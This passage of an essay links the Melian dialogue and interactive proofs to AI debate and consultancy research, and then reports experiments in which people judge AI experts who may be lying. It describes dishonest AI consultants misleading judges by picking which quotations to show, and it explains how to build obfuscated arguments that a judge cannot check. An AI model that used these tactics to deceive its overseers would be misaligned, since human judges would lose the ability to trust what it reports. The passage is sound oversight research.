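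The Melians take up this last remark. They say that if the Spartans follow their interest, they will come to Melos, because abandoning a colony would lose them the trust of their friends in Greece (5.106). This clever use of the Athenians' premise is easier to make in short exchanges than in reply to an hour's speech. The Athenians answer that following one's interest means staying safe, and that the Spartans avoid danger when they can. They ask whether the Spartans are likely to cross to an island while Athens controls the sea (5.107–109). The Melians could judge this for themselves, because they knew the Spartans and could see the Athenian fleet.

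The Athenians finish with the longest turn in the dialogue, more than 350 words in Crawley's English. They urge the Melians not to let the word "disgrace" lead them into ruin, and they state for the first time that Melos would become a tribute-paying ally and keep its land (5.111). When the Melians called submission slavery at the start, the Athenians had dismissed this as a presentiment about the future instead of explaining what they intended. Bosworth thinks submission would have been slavery only metaphorically. If so, the Athenians' restrictions may have weakened their case, since the mildness of the terms was one of their better arguments for surrender. The Athenians withdrew right after making the offer, and the Melians discussed it by themselves.

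### The refusal and the siege

The Melian leaders answered that their decision had not changed. They would not give up in a moment the freedom of a city that was seven hundred years old. They would trust in the gods and the Spartans, and they asked again for neutrality (5.112). The Athenians replied that only the Melians regarded the future as more certain than what was before their eyes.

The Athenians built a wall around the city. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, and the first time they brought in grain. That winter a Spartan army set out to invade the territory of Argos, but it turned back at the frontier because the sacrifices were unfavourable. Thucydides mentions no Spartan attempt to help Melos. Reinforcements arrived from Athens, there was treachery inside the city, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured,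 sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent five hundred settlers (5.114–116).

The envoys had been right about Sparta and the siege. They had given the Melians every chance to object to these predictions, and the Melians had objected without changing their minds. Bosworth concludes that the Melians should have surrendered at once on the best terms they could get. That may be so, but it does not make them responsible for what the Athenians did after they surrendered.

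### A sophists' contest?

Scholars disagree about how much Thucydides owed to the sophists here. Bosworth reports that A. W. Gomme considered the dialogue sophistic in both form and content, and that Colin Macleod compared the Athenians' methods with those of the two brothers in the *Euthydemus*. In a passage that Anastasopoulos quotes, Macleod also calls the dialogue "an ideal form of deliberation" that combines the practicality of a public speech with the precision of philosophical argument. Alker also considers it a formal disputation of the sophists' kind, but suggests that we may doubt the Athenians' sincerity in proposing it.

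Bosworth rightly objects that nobody in the dialogue uses skilful questions to make an opponent contradict himself. Most of the Melians' questions are rhetorical, and their request for neutrality is really a proposal. The Athenians had offered to settle each point before going on to the next, but after agreeing on the subject, the two sides settle almost nothing. They answer each other's objections in short turns, without the agreed steps on which Socrates built his refutations.

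Like Euthydemus, the Athenians controlled what the other side was allowed to say. But Socrates could escape Euthydemus and his brother by showing that their claims led to a conclusion they could not accept in front of their admirers. The Athenians had no audience to embarrass them, and they could lose every exchange at Melos and still keep their army there.

Bosworth traces the ban on arguments about justice to the envoys' position rather than to a theory of argument. The Athenian assembly had already ordered the expedition, and it had punished generals before for falling short of its wishes. Even if the Melians had shown that the attack was unjust, the generals would not have sailed home, so the envoys were telling them truthfully which arguments were useless. If this is correct, the invitation to object to anything they disliked was less generous than it sounds. The Melians could question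 whatever the Athenians said about interest and survival, but they had little chance of changing any decision except their own.

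## Interactive proofs: a weak questioner and an all-powerful answerer

The Melians could question the Athenians but could check few of their answers. Computer scientists have designed forms of questioning in which a weak questioner almost always catches a lie, however clever the answerer is, and they have proved how rarely a lie can succeed.

A colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She shows him one ball, puts both behind her back and tosses a coin where he can't see it. If it lands heads she shows him the same ball again, and if it lands tails she shows him the other. Then she asks whether she switched. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. She can check every answer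 without seeing the colours, because she knows whether she switched.

The test shows the questioner only that her friend can tell the balls apart. He would pass with two red balls if he noticed a scratch on one, so she has to make sure herself that they differ only in colour.

### Prover and verifier

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985. A prover tries to convince a verifier that some claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has only polynomial time, which means that the number of steps she can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length, such as its square or cube. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

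- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince her, except with a small probability.

*Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) allows a false claim to succeed at most half the time in a single run. If the verifier repeats the run *k* times and accepts only if the prover passes every time, a false claim's chance of success falls to at most 2^−*k*.

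Soundness covers every strategy a prover might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so attempts to convince the verifier of a false claim almost always fail. Goldreich assumes throughout that the verifier distrusts the prover, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof.

### Telling two networks apart

A network here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two networks are the same if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points with two lines each, but no renaming turns one into the other, because only the ring is in one piece. Large networks are harder to compare, since even twenty points can be renamed in more than two quintillion ways.

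If two networks are the same, the prover can write down the renaming, and the verifier can quickly check it. If they are different, he would have to show that every renaming fails, and in 2007 neither Goldreich nor Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, knew of a short written proof that works for every pair. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results that an OpenAI model had produced by October, has forty groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles announces one. But the prover can convince the verifier by answering questions:

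1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which network she started from.
4. She accepts if he is right and rejects the claim if he is wrong.

If the networks differ, the renamed copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are the same, a random renaming of the first is as likely to produce any given copy as a random renaming of the second. The copy then contains no information about the verifier's choice, so no amount of computing power can recover it. A lying prover is right half the time and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds.

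He would pass every time if he could see her choice. But secrecy is not always necessary. Arora and Barak explain a second method in which the prover sees all the verifier's coin tosses. It uses a list of every network that can be made by renaming either of the two originals. Apart from a correction for symmetrical networks, the list is twice as long if the originals differ. The verifier randomly chooses a rule that gives every network a code, randomly chooses a code, and asks the prover for a network on the list with that code. He succeeds noticeably more often when the list is twice as long. The prover knows exactly how she chose the question, but he learns it too late to change the length of the list.

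### Why predictable questions add nothing

Computer scientists call a kind of claim NP if every true claim of that kind has a written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. The claim that a sudoku has a solution is an example, since the prover can show the verifier the completed grid.

If the verifier tosses no coins, each of her questions follows by a fixed rule from the claim and the earlier answers. The prover can then work out the whole conversation in advance and hand her a transcript. She checks that each question is the one she would have asked and that the answers would have led her to accept. So an exchange with predictable questions can prove nothing that a written proof could not. Goldreich shows, as do Arora and Barak, that the same is true if the verifier insists on no risk of accepting a false claim, so she has to take a small risk of that error to gain anything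 from questioning.

Socrates complained that books cannot answer questions. An author who can predict his readers' questions can put the answers in the book, and a reader who would have asked only those questions gains nothing by meeting him. However, the mathematical result behind this assumes a reader who checks every line. Cicero worried about listeners who cannot follow a fast-moving argument, and stopping to ask even a predictable question may help them.

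### What questioning can prove

Unpredictable questions can settle a very large class of problems. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the problems with interactive proofs, known as IP, are exactly those in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

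Suppose two switches can each be on or off. At least one is on in three of the four possible settings, but a lying prover claims that at least one is on in all four.

1. The verifier writes 1 for on and 0 for off. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* then equals 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 if neither is, so adding up its values for the four settings gives the number in dispute.
2. She asks the prover to add together the expression's values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and to send her the result as a formula in *x*. The honest answer is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of *x*, a total of 3.
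3. The liar needs a total of 4, so he has to send something else, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
4. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of *x*. His formula gives 75. She works out the original expression herself for *x* = 37 and both values of *y*, and gets 37 + 1 = 38, so she knows that he lied.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the liar escapes only if the questioner happens to pick the one number where his formula agrees with the honest one. The chance of that is 1 in 101.

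With two switches, she could have tried all four settings. A hundred switches have more than 10^30 settings, but the questioning takes only about a hundred rounds, one for each switch. In each round, a false total forces the prover to send a false formula, and her random number almost always turns that formula into a false total for the next round. At the end she works out a single value for herself. In practice, the two parties use remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps the numbers manageable and makes it very unlikely that a false claim will go undetected.

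Goldreich suggests that the method works because its questions concern a generalised, arithmetical version of the original problem, in which a switch can take a value such as 37 instead of only on or off. A false claim about a hundred switches might be wrong about only one combination of settings, which the verifier would almost never find by trying combinations at random. In the arithmetical version, the same error affects the answers to most questions, so a random question nearly always exposes it.

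Shamir's theorem is proved without assumptions, but its importance depends on an unproved one. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside NP, which would mean that questioning can prove more than writing can, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, equals PSPACE. If it does, the verifier could work out every answer without a prover. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, Fortnow writes that whether P equals NP is still open and that there are no good approaches to the question. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

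### Three conditions

The verifier's protection depends on three things:

1. The prover cannot foresee her questions, or at least has to commit himself before he hears them.
2. She can check his answers with the little computing power she has.
3. She decides by a rule fixed in advance, which takes no account of how convincing he sounds. As Goldreich puts it, such procedures are "oblivious" to features like beauty and insight.

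Ctesippus' question about teeth in the *Euthydemus* came close to meeting all three, since the brothers could hardly have prepared for it and anyone could have checked the answer. A verifier would have counted their refusal to answer as a failure, but the brothers carried on with their display.

Most arguments in ordinary language are harder to check. A patient whose doctor recommends an operation can ask whatever she likes, but the doctor has probably heard her questions many times, and she cannot check what he says about the risks. She may also judge him partly by his manner. She could test his skill at reading scans by mixing in some whose diagnosis she already knows, much as the colour-blind woman tested her friend, but that would not show whether he is being honest about her operation.

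She could do better by asking a second doctor. Arora and Barak describe interactive proofs with two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning, and compare the provers to suspects whom the police interview in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story, but neither knows what the other is being asked, so an unexpected question can expose an inconsistency. Two provers can prove everything that one can, and probably more. But if both doctors learned the same mistake from the same textbook, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

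### An opponent in place of random questions

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested giving the weaker party a strong ally. Two equally able AI systems argue for opposite answers in short turns, and a human who knows less than they do judges the debate. The judge does not have to think of the right question, because each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

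"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, in which a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge. The program can solve the problems in P by itself, and those in NP if it checks an answer someone else supplies. It can solve harder problems if an opponent may object to the answer, and harder ones still with each additional round of replies. If the number of turns is polynomial and both sides play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE. Debate can therefore settle the same problems as interactive proofs, without needing random questions.

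One of their examples involves counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false, and Bob says which. She then divides that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about ten steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. For primes below a trillion, they would need about forty steps.

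Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies, and that debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested in each setting. In the example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he always knows. A real opponent may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find the error.

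### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this often happened when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below a certain number and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but saying which would require much of the work of finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it.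 They found no such explanation for the arguments about physics.

They also describe how to construct such an argument. The debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. The claim should support his answer and sound like something an honest person would say. He then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually he is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that he can easily support a false answer. He doesn't need to know where the argument goes wrong.

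The judge then hears one debater say that each step is very probably right and the other say that there is a mistake somewhere. She would hear the same thing if the argument were sound and a dishonest opponent were casting doubt on it. Checking a few steps will seldom help, because if one of two hundred steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Adeimantus' listeners have a similar complaint, but here somebody may have planned the argument so that no single step looks wrong.

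Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only conclusions with a written proof that she could check with the help of coin tosses. Such conclusions form the class MA, a version of NP that allows randomness, so debate loses most of the advantage it seemed to have over written proofs. They also point out that experts are often justified, from long experience, in being 90 per cent confident of something they cannot prove in steps a layperson could check. An honest expert may therefore have to defend a true conclusion with an argument that is not her real reason for believing it.

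Barnes and Christiano had more success with ambiguity. A dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Their remedy is to save a copy of the AI system as it was when it made the statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. This makes the questions unpredictable again, but it does not help an honest debater who does not know which step to ask about.

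### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. Human judgment settles the last claim they reach. After the first round, Alice scores only by correctly predicting whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she scores more the further off he is.

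Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but that they are not all true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points too low and she gains little. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Bob lost under the earlier rules because he could not find the false claim, but here Alice gains almost nothing because she cannot find it either. Aristotle thought a critic should say where an argument is weak. Bob cannot do that, but he can still give definite estimates.

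Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can beat any Bob, and that an honest Bob can on average beat a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. The first result assumes that Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up and that her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, nine of those findings could be wrong and a majority would still favour the drug. A mathematical proof with a hundred steps is not stable, since one false step can ruin it.

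An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will lose, even if she is right and both debaters know it. The protocol rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. Rejecting true arguments is the safer mistake if a false conclusion would do more harm than a missed truth, but it excludes some of the most careful reasoning people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of an argument, so that the protocol would handle only less exact evidence.

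Bob's guarantee also has weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so he may still lose on a particular one. The upper bound on the computing power he needs rises more than eightfold with each extra claim Alice can offer in a round, so the bound is useful only if she offers a few at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, because the procedure that constructs him has to consult the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training the two systems against each other could produce him, but experiments would have to test this. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

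Every such debate still ends with a human judgment, which the proof assumes is correct. A dishonest Alice could learn to exploit a mistake that people make repeatedly, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to later work.

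## Experiments in which people question one AI expert

Proofs about questioning assume that the verifier never misjudges what she checks, but people do, and researchers have measured how often by having them question experts who may be lying. In the usual set-up, called consultancy, a judge questions a more knowledgeable expert, who defends an answer that may be right or wrong. The expert is an AI system or a person standing in for one. Judges who could demand exact quotations did much better than chance, but dishonest experts still often fooled them, mainly by leaving out evidence that the judges did not know to ask for. In most of the experiments, people judged better when a second expert argued for the other answer.

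### The story that the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. They picked questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that unhurried readers got right. The judge saw the question and two possible answers, but not the story. General knowledge was little help with an invented plot, and nearly all the judges began by calling the two answers about equally likely. A consultancy then ran as follows:

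1. A random draw decides whether the consultant, who has read the story, will defend the right answer or the wrong one. The judge knows that the odds are even but not how the draw came out.
2. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotation from the story. The software highlights each quotation and shows its position, so the judge knows that it is genuine.
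3. The judge says how likely each answer is, and asks questions or demands more quotations.
4. The two of them continue until the judge decides to stop.

The judge's score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability she finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says "50 per cent" at the start and stops there scores −1. One who continues four times and ends 90 per cent sure scores about −0.35 if she is right and −3.5 if she is wrong, so claiming to be surer than she is can lower her score a great deal.

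In a debate, two experts who have both read the story defend opposite answers. Each gets half as much space as a consultant, so the judge has the same amount to read in each round as with a single consultant. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns. The judge can question either of them. Irving and colleagues had proposed debates of this kind.

Like Hippias' visitors, the judge in a consultancy chooses the questions but knows less than the one answering them. A judge who believed every consultant, or none of them, would be right half the time. To do better, she has to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

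### How often the judges were right

Most of the experts in the main comparison were students from New York University's debating team. Michael and colleagues wanted people who could argue well for a falsehood, as future AI systems might. The judges were right in 74 per cent of 96 consultancies and 84 per cent of 154 debates. A gap this large would be unlikely, but not very unlikely, to arise by chance (*p* = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time.

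Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates, 5.8 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent by the end. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average and debates 2.7, and consultants also quoted more in each round. A genuine quotation proves that a sentence is in the story, but the rest of the story may contradict it. In a debate, the judge can also learn something from what an opponent leaves unchallenged.

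The average score in consultancies was −1.24, so the typical judge would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" at once and asking nothing. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of this. The judges were right three times out of four, but they were so confident when wrong that they lost what they had gained. The average score in debates was higher, at −0.89.

Michael and colleagues examined the causes of the judges' mistakes. In 52 per cent of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common cause, at 46 per cent, was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. These percentages are rough, because there were only about 25 mistakes with each method, but they are some evidence that the two methods will respond differently to more skilful experts. In consultancy, a more skilful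 liar will hide evidence better from a judge questioning alone. In debate, a more skilful honest debater will overlook less evidence, but the liar will also be more skilful, and the experiment cannot show which improvement would matter more.

The study also tested GPT-4, then a leading AI model, as the expert. Judges were right in 80 per cent of its consultancies and 78 per cent of its debates, which is no real difference. In the consultancies, they were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Judges had learned to ask it about the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying. This worked only because GPT-4 was bad at deception, so the result is weak evidence of how judges would do against a better liar.

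### Seven missing words

Michael and colleagues published several complete transcripts, which they chose because they were interesting rather than typical. In one, careful questioning drew out the truth. The story, "Muck Man", is about "changelings", people whose bodies doctors have rebuilt to suit other planets. The question was about the primary benefit of becoming a changeling. The right answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

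The consultant began by quoting part of a sentence about the greater advantages of changeling bodies. The judge asked what the rest of the passage said and how someone might defend the other answer. The consultant admitted that the hero had become a changeling partly to shorten his sentence, but called this a secondary benefit. It later quoted passages about changelings who could glide between giant trees or jump like grasshoppers. After five rounds, the judge was 75 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

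But the judge kept asking for the text around the first fragment. In the sixth round, the consultant quoted a law that let convicts work as changelings for one year in place of five years of their sentence. In the seventh, the consultant supplied some of the words before it: "Unfortunately for planetary development companies", and then "High pay lured few". The judge could tell from the position numbers that text was missing between these two phrases, and insisted on seeing it. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge concluded that superhuman powers could not have been much of an attraction, and finished 90 per cent sure of the right answer.

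Every quotation in this exchange was genuine, but the consultant misled the judge by choosing where each one began and ended. The judge won by noticing a gap, without needing to know the story. However, the exchange lasted nine rounds, more than twice the average, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical.

### An invoice in a stolen car

Another judge was just as persistent but failed. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition and grenades to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the question was why. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant had an excellent quotation to support this, since Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

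The judge asked what evidence a dishonest person would use to defend the other answer. The consultant replied that the Cubans are later arrested with a cache of weapons, and added that it would be hard to build a case on that. The reply was true but left out who had arranged the arrest. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, neither of which mentioned the Cubans. After eleven rounds the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence, while remarking that the consultant might be hiding something.

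In the decisive sentence, Pashkov drops an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. The sentence comes fewer than thirty words before a passage that the consultant quoted in the sixth round. If the judge had asked for the text just before that passage, as the judge of "Muck Man" did with the fragment about changelings, the judge would have learned of the plot. Three rounds earlier, the judge had read that Pashkov slipped an invoice into his pocket while talking to the Cubans, and could have asked why. But by then the consultant had quoted from more than a dozen places, and nothing marked this one as important.

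A different judge heard a debate on the same question and at first leaned towards the wrong answer. The honest debater quoted the Cubans' complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The judge asked whether this meant Pashkov, and the debater found a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. In the third round the debater quoted the sentence about the invoice, and the judge became 99 per cent sure of the right answer. The judge's questions helped settle what the evidence meant, but the debater knew where to find it.

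The participants met regularly to compare tactics. They advised judges to ask for full quotations, to present the consultant with the case for the other answer, and to request passages picked at random. They warned judges not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions. They advised dishonest consultants to say that the story contained no evidence for the other side, or to seem helpful.

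Asking for random passages resembles the random questions in an interactive proof, but it is much weaker, because a lie about a story may conflict with only one sentence. A judge who sees 6 per cent of the text will probably miss that sentence.

### When the judge only reads

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories, but all the experts were AI models. Each session had three rounds. Human judges were right 78 per cent of the time with one expert and 88 per cent with two. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, so hearing from one expert helped even though that expert might be lying.

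Khan and colleagues ran each method in two versions. In the interactive version, the human judge could comment and ask questions after each round. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript and then chose an answer. Debate beat consultancy in both versions. In debates, judges who could intervene were exactly as accurate as judges who could only read. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges steer the discussion towards whatever confuses them. Perhaps the opposing expert had already raised most of the points a judge would have asked about.

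Michael and colleagues had kept the judge's questions in their debates because of problems they saw in early trials without them. Judges sometimes stayed confused about basic matters, and honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who had not read the story. These were impressions, whereas Khan and colleagues compared accuracy directly. But the experts in Khan and colleagues' experiments always argued for three rounds, so an honest debater could not stop too soon.

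In the static consultancies, another AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, questioned the consultant, and the human judge read the resulting conversation rather than a long speech. Comparing the two versions of consultancy therefore shows whether it matters who asks the questions, but not whether questioning itself matters.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the lone expert becomes more persuasive. A model wrote up to sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge, which was also an AI model. As the experts became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because the selection helped experts more when they were defending wrong answers. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

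More persuasive debaters, by contrast, made the judges more accurate, because the advantage of having the right answer grew. If human judges respond the same way, questioning a single expert will protect people least when the expert is much better at arguing than they are.

Human judges of consultancies again erred most often by failing to get key quotations from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In debates, the most common problem was again that the honest debater made a weak case, usually because it chose its quotations badly.

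### Questions without quotations

Both studies gave the judge certified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. People who question an AI system about medicine or history seldom have a tool to certify its evidence, although they can sometimes look things up.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debates between two AI experts made people's judgments more accurate and worked better than sessions with a single consultant.

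Because many people already have firm opinions about COVID-19, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten less familiar scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online across five experiments and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each person chose between two statements, said how confident they were, went through three rounds of consultancy or debate, and chose again. The rules forbade them to look anything up, and the experts had no source text to quote from.

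People given a debate read the two experts' arguments on a survey page and could not intervene. People given a consultancy had only one expert, but they used a chat platform, where they presumably typed their own questions.

Accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent among the 80 people in consultancies and rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 who read a debate. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but this group had started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If everyone in it had guessed at the end, their score would have been at least this far from 50 per cent about one time in six. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but weaker evidence that it left people better informed than a consultancy would have.

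The way people changed their minds is more revealing:

| | One expert (80 people) | Two experts (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Average confidence before | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 |

Consultants changed more minds than debates did, but towards the wrong answer about as often as towards the right one. We would expect this if people tended to move towards whatever the consultant argued for, since consultants defended true statements in some runs and false ones in others. People who questioned a consultant also gained the most confidence, although they became no more accurate.

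An opponent can help even without certified quotations, as in one debate about what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement was that it supported research and then gave up because such flights were not viable. The debater defending this argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist, but the other debater had already pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was carrying passengers from 1976. Many readers will know of Concorde and see at once that it undermines the false statement. A person questioning only the dishonest expert would have had to think of Concorde unprompted.

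Carro and colleagues had first asked everyone a broader question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among people who got this wrong, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20 to 44 per cent after a debate but fell from 38 to 34 per cent after a consultancy. So debate helped most when people began with a false belief about the topic, but more than half of these people still chose the wrong statement afterwards.

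In another of the experiments, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes. The discussion raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 but left their accuracy at about 62 or 63 per cent. Conversations with an expert had also made people more confident but no more accurate, although these groups included no expert arguing for an answer.

### An AI model as the judge

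If people fail to ask the right questions, they might let another AI model do the questioning and judging. Carro and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the expert. Its accuracy fell from about 84 per cent to about 77 per cent after it questioned a consultant. After debates it fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop might be due to chance. The model probably had most of the facts already, so the experts could add little and could talk it out of many correct answers.

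The researchers then instructed the model to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. When it began with the true belief, questioning a consultant reduced its accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent. When it began with the false belief, accuracy rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Both changes are consistent with the model deferring to the only expert it heard. Debates instead tended to push the model slightly further towards the belief it had been told to hold.

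Results with other AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after debates when it had no assigned belief, while the small model Gemma fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Gemma and two other small models were also much more likely to favour whichever argument came first. Using an AI model as the judge therefore does not reliably solve the problem, even when the model knows more about the subject than most people.

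### One expert or two, but always some questions

None of these studies compared people who questioned an expert with people who only heard that expert make a speech. They compared one expert with two, and every consultancy included questions from somebody. When a consultant deceives a judge 40 per cent of the time, the questions may have been useless, or the consultant might have deceived her even more often without them. The exchange about "Muck Man" suggests that questions can help, because an uninterrupted speech would probably have left out the seven missing words. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people became more confident but not more accurate, which suggests that questioning may do harm by making people feel they have tested something. But they might have become just as confident after reading a speech.

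Judges of consultancies were right about three quarters of the time in the reading tasks but only about half the time in the newest experiment, and the studies also differ in too many ways to show why. Certified quotations are a likely reason, since they gave judges in the reading tasks something to check. But Claude Opus 4.5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4-Turbo, and the people recruited online had far less practice than the New York judges, who took part for months and saw the right answer after every session.

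The judges in the reading tasks knew that the consultant was as likely to be defending the wrong answer as the right one, a warning that people rarely get about a real adviser. A patient or a voter who assumes that an adviser is honest might not ask for the missing words. But the rules also made honest consultants harder to recognise than usual. An honest adviser can say "I'm not sure" or mention the best evidence against her own view, while these consultants had to defend their assigned answer to the end.

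To isolate the effect of questioning, researchers could have each consultant defend one answer to two groups of judges. One group would read a single long statement, and the other would ask questions and receive the same amount of text in reply. Half the consultants would defend wrong answers, as before. If questioning protects people, the second group should reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

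## Experiments comparing a chatbot conversation with a written message

Since 2024, several research teams have run experiments in which, roughly, an AI system argues for the same conclusion with two groups of people and only one group can reply. If replying protects people from a persuader, that group should be harder to persuade. In the largest experiment, a conversation changed people's minds more than a short written message did. Most of the others found no clear difference, and none found that people who could reply were clearly harder to persuade. Unlike the experiments with consultants, these measure how far people change their minds, not whether they end up right.

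### Nine minutes of conversation or 200 words

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Many then had a conversation with an AI system instructed to argue for the position, and everyone rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average second rating of those who had the conversation minus that of a control group whom no AI had tried to persuade on the issue.

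Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, or continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, so they generally chose to continue longer than they had to.

Some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message that they could not reply to. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the persuader, a conversation moved people 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than a message did. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so a short speech from an AI that took no questions had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

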